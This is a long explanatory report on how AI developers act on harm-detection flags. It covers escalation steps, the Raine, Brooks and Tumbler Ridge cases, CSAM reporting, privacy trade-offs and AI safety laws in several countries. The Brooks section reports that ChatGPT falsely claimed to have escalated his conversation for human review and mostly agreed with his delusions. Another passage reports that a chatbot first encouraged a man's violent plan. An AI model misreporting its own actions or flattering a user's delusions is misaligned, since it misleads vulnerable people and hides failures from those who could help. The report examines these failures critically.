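Under most definitions, disputed speech is more common than 1 in 100,000 exchanges, which would raise a detector's measured precision. But that precision depends on who labelled the examples. A government that counts criticism of its leader as harmful could report high precision for a detector that blocks what its citizens want to read.

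## What happens after a flag

A correct flag doesn't protect anyone by itself, because a detector can mark a conversation as dangerous while the chatbot keeps answering. To prevent harm, the developer has to act on the flag, and the action has to work. The share of harmful exchanges that detection stops is therefore

r × d × e,

where r is the detector's recall, d is the share of its correct flags that the developer acts on, and e is the share of those actions that prevent the harm.

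Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous conversations, the developer acts on half of those flags, and half of the actions work. Detection then stops about 24% of the harm. A perfect detector would raise that only to 25%, but acting on 90% of the flags would raise it to 43%. Developers have published many measurements of how often detectors catch dangerous conversations, but very few of how often they act on flags or how often those actions work.

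### From a block to a call to the police

A developer can respond to a flag in several ways, and the more serious responses do more damage when the flag is wrong.

| Step | What it can achieve | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | Keeps this output from the user | A lost answer |
| Show a warning or a hotline | May persuade the user to stop or get help | An irritating message |
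| End the chat or pause the account | Interrupts a long conversation | Hours or days without the service |
| Ban the user | Ends access under that name | A lost account and the work stored in it |
| Notify a parent or other contact | Lets someone nearby step in | A private matter revealed |
| Report to NCMEC or the police | Lets the authorities protect a victim | An innocent person under investigation |

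Software can take the milder steps alone. At OpenAI, people review a flag before the company bans a user or reports them to the police. The reviewers also consider the user's behavior over time, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk with structured criteria.

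Blocking an answer is enough when the harm depends on it, as with a weapon recipe. But a suicidal teenager is still in danger after the chatbot stops answering, and so are the classmates of someone planning a school shooting. The output is only a small part of the danger in these cases, so it is hardest to avoid the most intrusive steps, such as alerting another person who may be able to prevent the harm.

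Notifying a parent is a compromise between telling nobody and calling the police. OpenAI sends these notices when its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversation. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, the notices often didn't arrive. OpenAI announced a similar feature in 2026 that lets adults choose a trusted contact.

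### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they allege in their complaint that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.

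In *First Amended Complaint*, Raine and Raine allege that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" the pattern of their son's decline. They say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also argue in the complaint that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations with the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

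OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI programmed it to act, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI says the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

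These are claims by the two sides in a lawsuit, not findings by a court. Both main numbers could be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times while a detector flags 377 messages. If so, the dispute is largely about whether recommending help was an adequate response. Recommending help left a teenager in crisis to decide whether to seek it. ChatGPT had no parental alerts at the time, and OpenAI introduced its parental controls that September.

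The scores also show a weakness in judging messages one by one. Slightly more than half of the flags had confidence scores of 50% or less, and a developer might reasonably ignore any one of those. Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence. Even if half of the 23 highest-scoring flags were wrong, about a dozen would remain. OpenAI has since acknowledged that a message can seem harmless by itself but belong to a pattern, within or across conversations, that suggests danger. It says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns.

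### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcript, which runs to more than a million words.

OpenAI and MIT had developed and publicly released detectors for chatbot behavior that can reinforce delusions, and Adler ran them on the transcript. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Those percentages come from a sample of 200 messages, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

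OpenAI's detectors flagged the chats repeatedly, but only when Adler applied them afterwards. Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using them. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). On this evidence, OpenAI had a working detector but may never have switched it on, which is a different failure from ignoring its flags.

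The percentages would mean more alongside figures for harmless chats. ChatGPT probably agrees with most people who ask it to improve a cover letter, so a detector of agreement might flag many of those chats too. But the right response to this kind of flag can be mild. Adler suggests nudging users to end a long session and start a new one, which software could do without anyone reading the chat. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

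When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. According to Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and a few hours later it said the conversation was "marked for human review" as a serious incident. Both statements were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't request a human review or see whether an automatic flag existed.

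A false promise like this can do more harm than having no report button, because a user who believes it may stop looking for a real way to complain. Brooks kept looking and wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. When he asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team, he got a general message about chatbot errors, and a third attempt went no better.

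A reporting system failed here too, even though the complainant was persistent and articulate. Adler recommends staffing support teams to recognise such cases. He also wants developers to give chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and test whether the chatbots describe those features honestly. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

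### Tumbler Ridge

Before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw signs of an imminent risk and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders concluded that the case didn't meet their threshold for a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI banned the account in 2025 and told nobody outside the company.

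The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI didn't detect it until the Royal Canadian Mounted Police released the attacker's name after the shooting. The Wall Street Journal first reported OpenAI's internal debate, and the company has since apologised.

These facts are less disputed than those in the Raine case, but they don't show that calling the police would have prevented the attack. The police might have found no grounds to act. One terrible case is also a poor basis for judging a threshold, because OpenAI's reviewers presumably see many violent conversations by people who never hurt anyone. A threshold low enough to include this account might have led OpenAI to report many of those people too.

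The ban is harder to defend as a complete response. If OpenAI thought the conversations were dangerous enough to ban the person, it had reason to worry about what they would do next, and losing a chatbot account doesn't stop anyone from carrying out an attack. The ban also didn't keep the person off ChatGPT, because they used a second account.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada's government that it would set up direct contacts with the country's police so that referrals would reach them quickly. It also promised to tailor ChatGPT's responses to users in distress more closely to local circumstances. In a letter reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company says it had revised its referral criteria several months earlier with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts.

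OpenAI published a fuller policy on April 28. It still refers a case to the police only when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, but it now describes the criteria as flexible. A user doesn't have to name a target, a weapon and a time, since someone planning an attack may never type all of that into ChatGPT. The flexible criteria should catch more real threats. They also make mistakes more likely, because reviewers have to infer a plan from less information.

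Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't give a figure for any earlier quarter for comparison, name the countries involved, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. That could mean that OpenAI is careful or that it misses many cases. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many flagged cases reviewers read, how many they referred, how many of those the police considered credible, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred.

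OpenAI disclosed the referrals on October 30, in a post that also announced new limits. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them. It won't reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused, even when the facts are available elsewhere. ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests they intend violence.

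These changes affect what the model refuses. The limits on discussing past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so a historian is refused the same details as someone who wants to imitate an attack. OpenAI has in effect decided that the chatbot can't reliably tell them apart on this subject. People can still ask how attacks affected communities and how to spot warning signs.

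ChatGPT will be able to end a chat on its own when the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting somebody, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for pauses. These alerts address one fault in the Tumbler Ridge response by letting someone besides the company and the user know about a ban for violence, but they cover only teenagers whose parents have linked accounts.

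OpenAI has promised to publish the results every six months in a Community Safety Report. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company says the report will include anonymised examples, policy changes and relevant data. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing specific figures, such as referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats ended automatically. Publishing only the total number of referrals again would not resolve the main uncertainty, which is how those referrals turned out.

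### Warnings and reports about child abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a graduated response to people who look for CSAM. ChatGPT interrupts them with a warning that explains the consequences and points them towards help. The company removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while specialist support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that the warnings appear when users ask for material that sexualises children.

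The company developed the approach with groups including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. The idea is that some people will stop if somebody confronts them early and offers help. A 24-hour pause also does limited damage if the detector is wrong. But a determined offender can wait a day or use an open-weight model. It is too early to know how many people the warnings deter.

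OpenAI also reports CSAM and child endangerment to NCMEC. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two police referrals a day for violence in the following quarter. A reviewer can often recognise an abuse image on sight, but judging a threat requires guessing what someone will do.

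OpenAI explains that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. The total therefore doesn't show the number of offenders, and a rise could mean more abuse, better detection or more reports about the same cases.

Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, but this may involve fewer people, because one person can open several accounts. Neither company's total measures how many children or other potential victims its actions protected.

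People also have to review the reports, and police and charities say they are finding it harder to keep up with the volume of material, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026). If an investigator spends time on a harmless family photo or tries to identify a child who doesn't exist, a real child may wait longer for help. This is one reason OpenAI's new detector separately estimates whether an image is AI-generated. A developer that sends every weak flag to NCMEC can make its own figures look impressive while making investigators' work harder.

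OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. Sharing these signals may help other companies recognise an offender who leaves ChatGPT, but it could also spread a mistake if another company acts on a wrong flag without rechecking it.

### The privacy objection

The failures in these cases are a reason for developers to act on more flags, but doing so requires looking more closely at what people write, which privacy advocates already find troubling.

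A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, described on Slashdot, found that about 10% appeared to involve people discussing their emotions, role-playing or looking for social contact. Some included highly private information. Users had made these conversations public by creating links to them, though some may not have realised this. Chats that were never shared are probably more revealing.

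A detector has to check all of these conversations to find the few that are dangerous. Even if nobody reads the result, some people object to software judging what they say about their marriage or their health. They have done nothing suspicious, and they usually can't see the policy in enough detail to know what will be flagged.

The objection is stronger when people read the conversations. OpenAI limits reviewers' access, has them work in secure systems and requires confidentiality, but the user hasn't chosen these readers and may never learn about them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, about a dozen employees reviewed one person's conversations. Most people would accept that for a future mass murderer, but reviewers have to read a conversation before they can tell whether the user is planning a murder or writing a novel.

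Later review also requires the developer to keep the conversation. Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Stored conversations can leak, and governments can ask for them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for users' content, 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests, which are small numbers for a service of ChatGPT's size.

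Monitoring may also discourage people from seeking help. A new parent can have frightening, unwanted thoughts of hurting the baby without any wish to act on them. If she thinks a reviewer might call the police, she may tell nobody, including the chatbot that could have encouraged her to see a doctor. No developer can count the conversations people decided not to have, so this harm won't appear in a transparency report.

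Partly for this reason, OpenAI has treated self-harm differently from threats to others. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that in 2025 OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The company's 2026 policy also allows it to notify the police only about risks to others. Critics of its handling of the Raine case want it to do more, but a police visit isn't always safe for someone in crisis.

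Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with serious mental illness, told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned violence and wanted to provoke the police into shooting him. Nolan reports that the chatbot's first replies appeared to encourage him, before its safety filters took effect and it urged him to get help. That day his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. The call didn't come from OpenAI, but a company's referral to the police could lead to the same kind of encounter, with officers who know even less about the person.

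Mistaken referrals are likely even if reviewers are careful. If 90% of OpenAI's 200 referrals were justified, about 20 people were referred to the police without good reason in three months. If 1% of its reports to NCMEC were mistaken, it sent more than 1,200 wrong reports in half a year, though several could concern the same person. OpenAI hasn't published either error rate.

### A farmer in Brazil

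OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. One of its two examples is a link to a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to Rijo's summary of the report, investigators allege that for two months the farmer used ChatGPT to discuss killing his son, who is eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

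The authorities held the farmer for 54 days. They released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's answers.

If the accusation is true, a flag may have saved a child's life, and no block or hotline could have protected him as well, because the police could keep the father away from him. If it is false, a man spent almost two months in custody and lost contact with his son because of text he typed into a chatbot. The public evidence doesn't show which is the case. Rijo's account comes from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, and an arrest doesn't prove that there was a plot.

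The missing answers that the lawyer complained about could matter in other cases too. A violent message could be part of a story that the user and the chatbot were writing together. The chatbot might have suggested the violent idea first, or it might have treated the message as a joke and the user then confirmed that it was. Investigators and the defence need both sides of the exchange to distinguish these cases. Sending the police only the user's messages may look better for privacy, but it can hurt the user.

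The case also can't be one of the 200 referrals if the reported dates are correct. The person was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, which would have begun around June 20, before the third quarter. OpenAI's other example, a cyberstalking case in Florida, isn't much evidence about violent plots in general either, and two news reports are weak support for a claim about hundreds of referrals.

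### Ways to limit the intrusion

Supporters of detection reply that a developer can act on flags without reading everything. A company could, for example, reserve human review for CSAM and credible threats to life, and let software handle milder problems by blocking an answer or suggesting a hotline. Someone discussing a divorce or an illegal drug would then have little reason to fear a reviewer.

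However, it is hard to keep the categories narrow. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI described flexible referral criteria, and it later announced that it would end chats over signs of a fixation on violence. Each change responded to a real danger but also applied the safeguards to more people. Publishing the policy and its error rates would at least let outsiders see when the categories widen.

Automated checks can also reduce the number of conversations that people read. In the hypothetical chatbot with a billion exchanges a day, a second detector cut the flags awaiting human review from about a million to fewer than 19,000. This helps users whose main worry is a stranger reading their chats, but it doesn't satisfy those who object to the scanning itself, because software still scans every exchange.

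In a study of delusional spirals like Brooks's, Moore and colleagues at Stanford suggested adding filters that flag potentially harmful conversations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*. They acknowledged that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. They also want lawmakers to set standards for flagging sensitive conversations and clear rules for escalating a crisis. With such rules, users would know in advance when a conversation might be shared outside the chat, which would address part of the fear that keeps people from asking for help.

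A developer can investigate some problems without identifying anyone. It can have software summarise conversations, remove names and other personal details, and group the summaries by topic. Staff then see only groups large enough to hide each individual. Anthropic uses such groups to study how people use Claude. Staff could learn this way that a new model has started flattering thousands of users, and the developer could fix the model without reading any of their chats. The method wouldn't help with a lone attacker, because it is designed to hide unusual individuals.

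Encryption offers stronger protection. In an encrypted messaging app, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. A chatbot is the recipient, so the computer running it has to process readable text. A service can still keep the text from its own staff by running the model on the user's device or on sealed hardware that the company can't inspect. It can also encrypt saved chats with a key that only the user holds.

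A detector can run inside such a system and block a weapon recipe before the user sees it. But the flag stays inside the system, so the company can't have a person review it, connect it with the user's other accounts, or send a report to NCMEC or the police. The company also can't examine past flags to find out which were wrong, so it has to rely on its own tests and on conversations that users choose to share.

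The system could instead release a conversation to reviewers only when the detector is very confident. That would restore human review for the clearest cases, but users' privacy would depend on the detector's false positive rate, and reviewers still couldn't read a low-scoring conversation that later turned out to matter. An encrypted service may give up fairly little when a block can stop the harm, but it gives up any chance of warning someone about a threat like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

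## What the law requires

OpenAI mostly sets its own threshold for reporting a violent user to the police. Developers have less choice about sexual images, which many of the binding rules on harmful AI outputs cover. Some laws apply once a company knows about a piece of harmful material. Others require companies to look for such material, or to design products that are unlikely to generate it.

| Law | Main duty | Applies since |
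|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | May 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Accept and decide on notices of illegal content | February 2024 |
| Australian standards and codes | Disrupt the making of abuse and terrorist material, and protect children from other harmful content | December 2024, extended in March 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | March 2025 |
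| China's generative AI measures | Stop and remove illegal content, and handle complaints | August 2023 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act's "nudifier" ban | Offer no system that lacks adequate safeguards against sexual fakes | December 2026 |

### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is a notice and takedown law, meaning that a service must remove material once someone reports it. The Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process.

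The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the platform duties since May 19, 2026. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the picture or video and any known identical copies. The person shown needs no account and doesn't have to list the copies. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so ignoring 100 valid requests could cost a platform more than $5 million.

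The law relies on reports, but the duty to find copies also requires platforms to do a small amount of searching. A platform can find copies by matching numerical signatures, as PhotoDNA does. But an AI tool can produce a slightly different fake in seconds. The new picture isn't an identical copy, so the victim would have to find it and file another report.

The Act covers public websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for users' material, or that regularly publish or host intimate images without consent. In May, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including X, of their duties. A private chatbot probably falls outside the Act because it isn't primarily a forum, but the law firm ZwillGen points out that the Act never defines "primarily". The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, thinks the test applies to each service separately. If so, a public image feed could fall under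 the Act even if the same company's chatbot doesn't.

The FTC started with warnings, writing on May 20 to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, according to its announcement. The letter (FTC, 2026) told each company that staff had reason to believe it was covered by the law and had no process for removal requests. It asked for a compliance plan within 48 hours but wasn't a formal finding. By September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was inviting complaints about platforms that had missed the removal deadline.

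These letters also show the limits of the removal duty. A nudify site could comply by adding a request form and deleting the images victims report, while its tool went on making new ones.

Free-expression groups worry that platforms will remove too much. JD Supra's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform* explains that the Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty, so the safe choice in a doubtful case is to delete it. That seems acceptable for a nude picture of a private person, but it is more troubling if a politician uses a false request to suppress an embarrassing news photo.

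### Europe's notices and its ban on general monitoring

The EU's Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content but, unlike the American law, sets no fixed deadline. A hosting service, which stores material at a user's request, must let anyone report an item electronically. It must decide in a timely and objective way and give reasons to any user whose material it restricts. All but the smallest online platforms must also offer an internal appeal. Most of the 14 AI tools that Gao and colleagues studied didn't clearly offer one.

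A host generally isn't liable for users' illegal material that it doesn't know about. A precise, well-supported notice can count as knowledge, and the host must then act quickly to keep its protection.

Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation on these services to monitor what users store or send, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Supporters of this rule want to protect private communication and lawful speech from constant checking. Critics say it leaves victims to search for illegal material themselves.

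Courts can still order narrower searches. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Facebook posts insulting the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, under an earlier law with a similar ban. It held that a court could order Facebook to remove identical posts, and equivalent ones if Facebook didn't have to assess each independently. Companies may choose to search more widely, and under Article 7 they don't lose their protection merely for doing so in good faith.

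The Act is easier to apply to material that users post than to a chatbot's private answers. If someone posts an AI-made picture on a social network, the network must deal with notices about it. A chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model, so the provider may not count as merely hosting it. In that case, the provider couldn't rely on a host's protection from liability, and it would have a weak argument that the monitoring ban excuses it from checking what its model produces.

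### Duties to look for harmful material

Australia requires more than notice and takedown. Its industry standard for websites, apps and AI services, in force since December 22, 2024, covers CSAM and material that promotes terrorism, among other things. Generative AI services with a significant risk of producing such material must disrupt and deter attempts to make it, test their models regularly, and fix the weaknesses they find. Sites that distribute models also have duties, which matters most for open-weight models.

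Additional codes took effect on March 9, 2026. They require AI companion services to keep sexual material and content encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating away from children, including by checking users' ages when the risk is high. Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Supporters of the codes can cite the gaps eSafety found in how Chub AI handled self-harm. However, age checks collect information about adults as well as children.

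The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom's codes describe ways to comply, some of which use "proactive technology", the Act's term for tools that look for content or behavior without waiting for a report. The first codes recommended that certain file-sharing services and large platforms match uploads against known child sexual abuse material. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed adding tools to detect new abuse images and several other kinds of illegal content, provided the tools were accurate enough.

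The Act also protects some privacy by barring Ofcom's codes from recommending proactive technology that analyses private communications. But under a separate power, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against CSAM, even in private messages.

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social platforms and search engines, which left a gap for chatbots. The Act covers a chatbot if people can share its outputs with other users on the service, if it searches several websites, or if it produces pornography. It might not cover a chatbot that only talks privately to a single user. In February 2026, after the Grok scandal, the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, including those used only in private.

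Under China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for example by retraining) and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also offer an easy-to-use complaints channel and publish its complaint-handling procedure and response times.

A Chinese technical document from 2024 sets refusal rates for the safety assessment. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid those subjects altogether.

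Limiting both errors is a good idea that Western lawmakers could copy. But the two percentages don't measure whether the list of forbidden subjects is fair, and illegal content in China includes material that incites people to subvert the state.

### The EU's ban on "nudifiers"

The EU's AI Act now bans tools that make sexual fakes. The amendments that added the ban, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July, according to the law firm Cooley. The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

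The AI Act ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions under which a provider breaks the law, one of which is that the system's intended purpose is to make such material.

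The other condition covers general image generators. It applies if sexual fakes are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes to the system, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must both reliably prevent the material and "correct observed or reported misuse", so a provider can't rely on reports alone.

The law does not prescribe a method. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

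Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, said that victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image, but "now we are stopping it at source". Prevention is the law's main advantage over the Take It Down Act, because a victim who never learns of a fake can't ask anyone to remove it. The Digital Services Act still matters once a picture is online, and *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* (Yokota, 2026) recommends reading the two laws together.

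The AI Act gives no figure for how reliable a safeguard must be, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's detectors for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which caught most violating images but not all, are reliable enough. It is also unclear how much fine-tuning of an open-weight model amounts to a significant technical change. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

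Systems also can't verify consent from a photo, so most providers will probably refuse all sexual edits of real people, including the few with genuine consent. That loss is small compared with the harm to victims, but critics of a similar American law think such laws can be badly drafted.

Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block it. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, condemned both nudify apps and Grok's conduct but called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. The EU's ban is narrower in at least one respect, because an edit doesn't count as manipulation unless it exposes more of a person's intimate parts or changes a sexual act. Providers can therefore still offer ordinary retouching.

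Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include helping people make chemical or biological weapons. They must also report serious incidents. Developers can choose among refusals, detectors and restricted access, as long as they can justify the result.

### California's law and the duty of care

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and take reasonable measures against sexually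 explicit images.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret on its own, like OpenAI's total of reports to NCMEC.

Regulators can check a protocol more easily than a chatbot's behavior, but a company can publish a good protocol and follow it badly. Supporters of a general duty of care therefore want the law to require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Lorna Woods and William Perrin developed this idea for social media at the Carnegie UK Trust, and it influenced the Online Safety Act. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other defective products.

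American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

c < p × L,

where c is the cost of the precaution, p is the reduction in the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a detector would cost $1 million a year and lower the annual chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $5 million, so leaving it out would be careless.

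This standard becomes stricter as detectors get cheaper. A court could excuse a small company for leaving out detectors as expensive as Anthropic's first ones, but be much less willing to excuse it for leaving out the far cheaper ones that followed. Supporters like this flexibility because a law that named one technique would soon be out of date.

Opponents say that a flexible standard tells developers too little in advance, and that a jury looking back at a death may find almost any precaution reasonable. A proper value for c includes the harm to scientists a detector wrongly blocks and to users whose privacy it reduces, but this harm can be overlooked because those people usually aren't in the courtroom. A developer that fears only lawsuits over harm it failed to prevent would have good reason to refuse too many requests.

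### Oregon's suit against OpenAI

US states are acting without waiting for a new duty of care. Oregon sued OpenAI in Multnomah County Circuit Court on November 17, 2026, alleging that the company endangers children and misleads parents about ChatGPT's safety (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*).

Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. Two years earlier, the state had warned companies that this law already applied to AI (Rosenblum, 2024, *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company’s*). The 53-page complaint asks for stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

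Oregon argues that OpenAI knew ChatGPT lacked adequate protection for minors but kept presenting it as safe. It says the company often fails to confirm parental consent, that users can easily get around the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, and that parents got no alert when a young user raised suicide or eating disorders. The last allegation resembles the Youth AI Safety Institute's findings, which OpenAI disputes. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no single incident in Oregon had prompted the suit.

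OpenAI didn't immediately respond to OPB's request for comment. It had answered earlier state lawsuits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. No court has yet decided whether Oregon's allegations are true.

Eight other states had sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court orders changing how ChatGPT works (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

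Florida had filed a broader case first, in June. According to PPC Land (2026), its ten counts include negligence (a lack of reasonable care) and strict liability, which can apply to a defective product even if its maker was careful.

Consumer protection law lets the states challenge what OpenAI said about its product without proving that a particular answer caused a particular death. But this focus on a company's statements also limits what the law can achieve. A developer could respond by improving its safeguards, or by making fewer safety claims in its advertising so that it has fewer statements to defend.

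### Section 230 and a model's own words

OpenAI's legal risk also depends on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from many lawsuits over other people's material. Courts cannot treat a service as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

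Most of the argument is about those last words. A defamatory Facebook post is written by a user, but when a chatbot falsely states that a teacher has a criminal conviction, the accusation comes from the developer's model. The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't give generative AI this protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

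The legal scholar Jess Miers has argued for legal protection for developers. A model responds to a user's prompt and draws on text that other people wrote, so one can compare it with a search engine that summarizes a page. Supporters also fear that without protection, only the richest companies could afford the lawsuits, and that all developers would make their models avoid controversial people and subjects.

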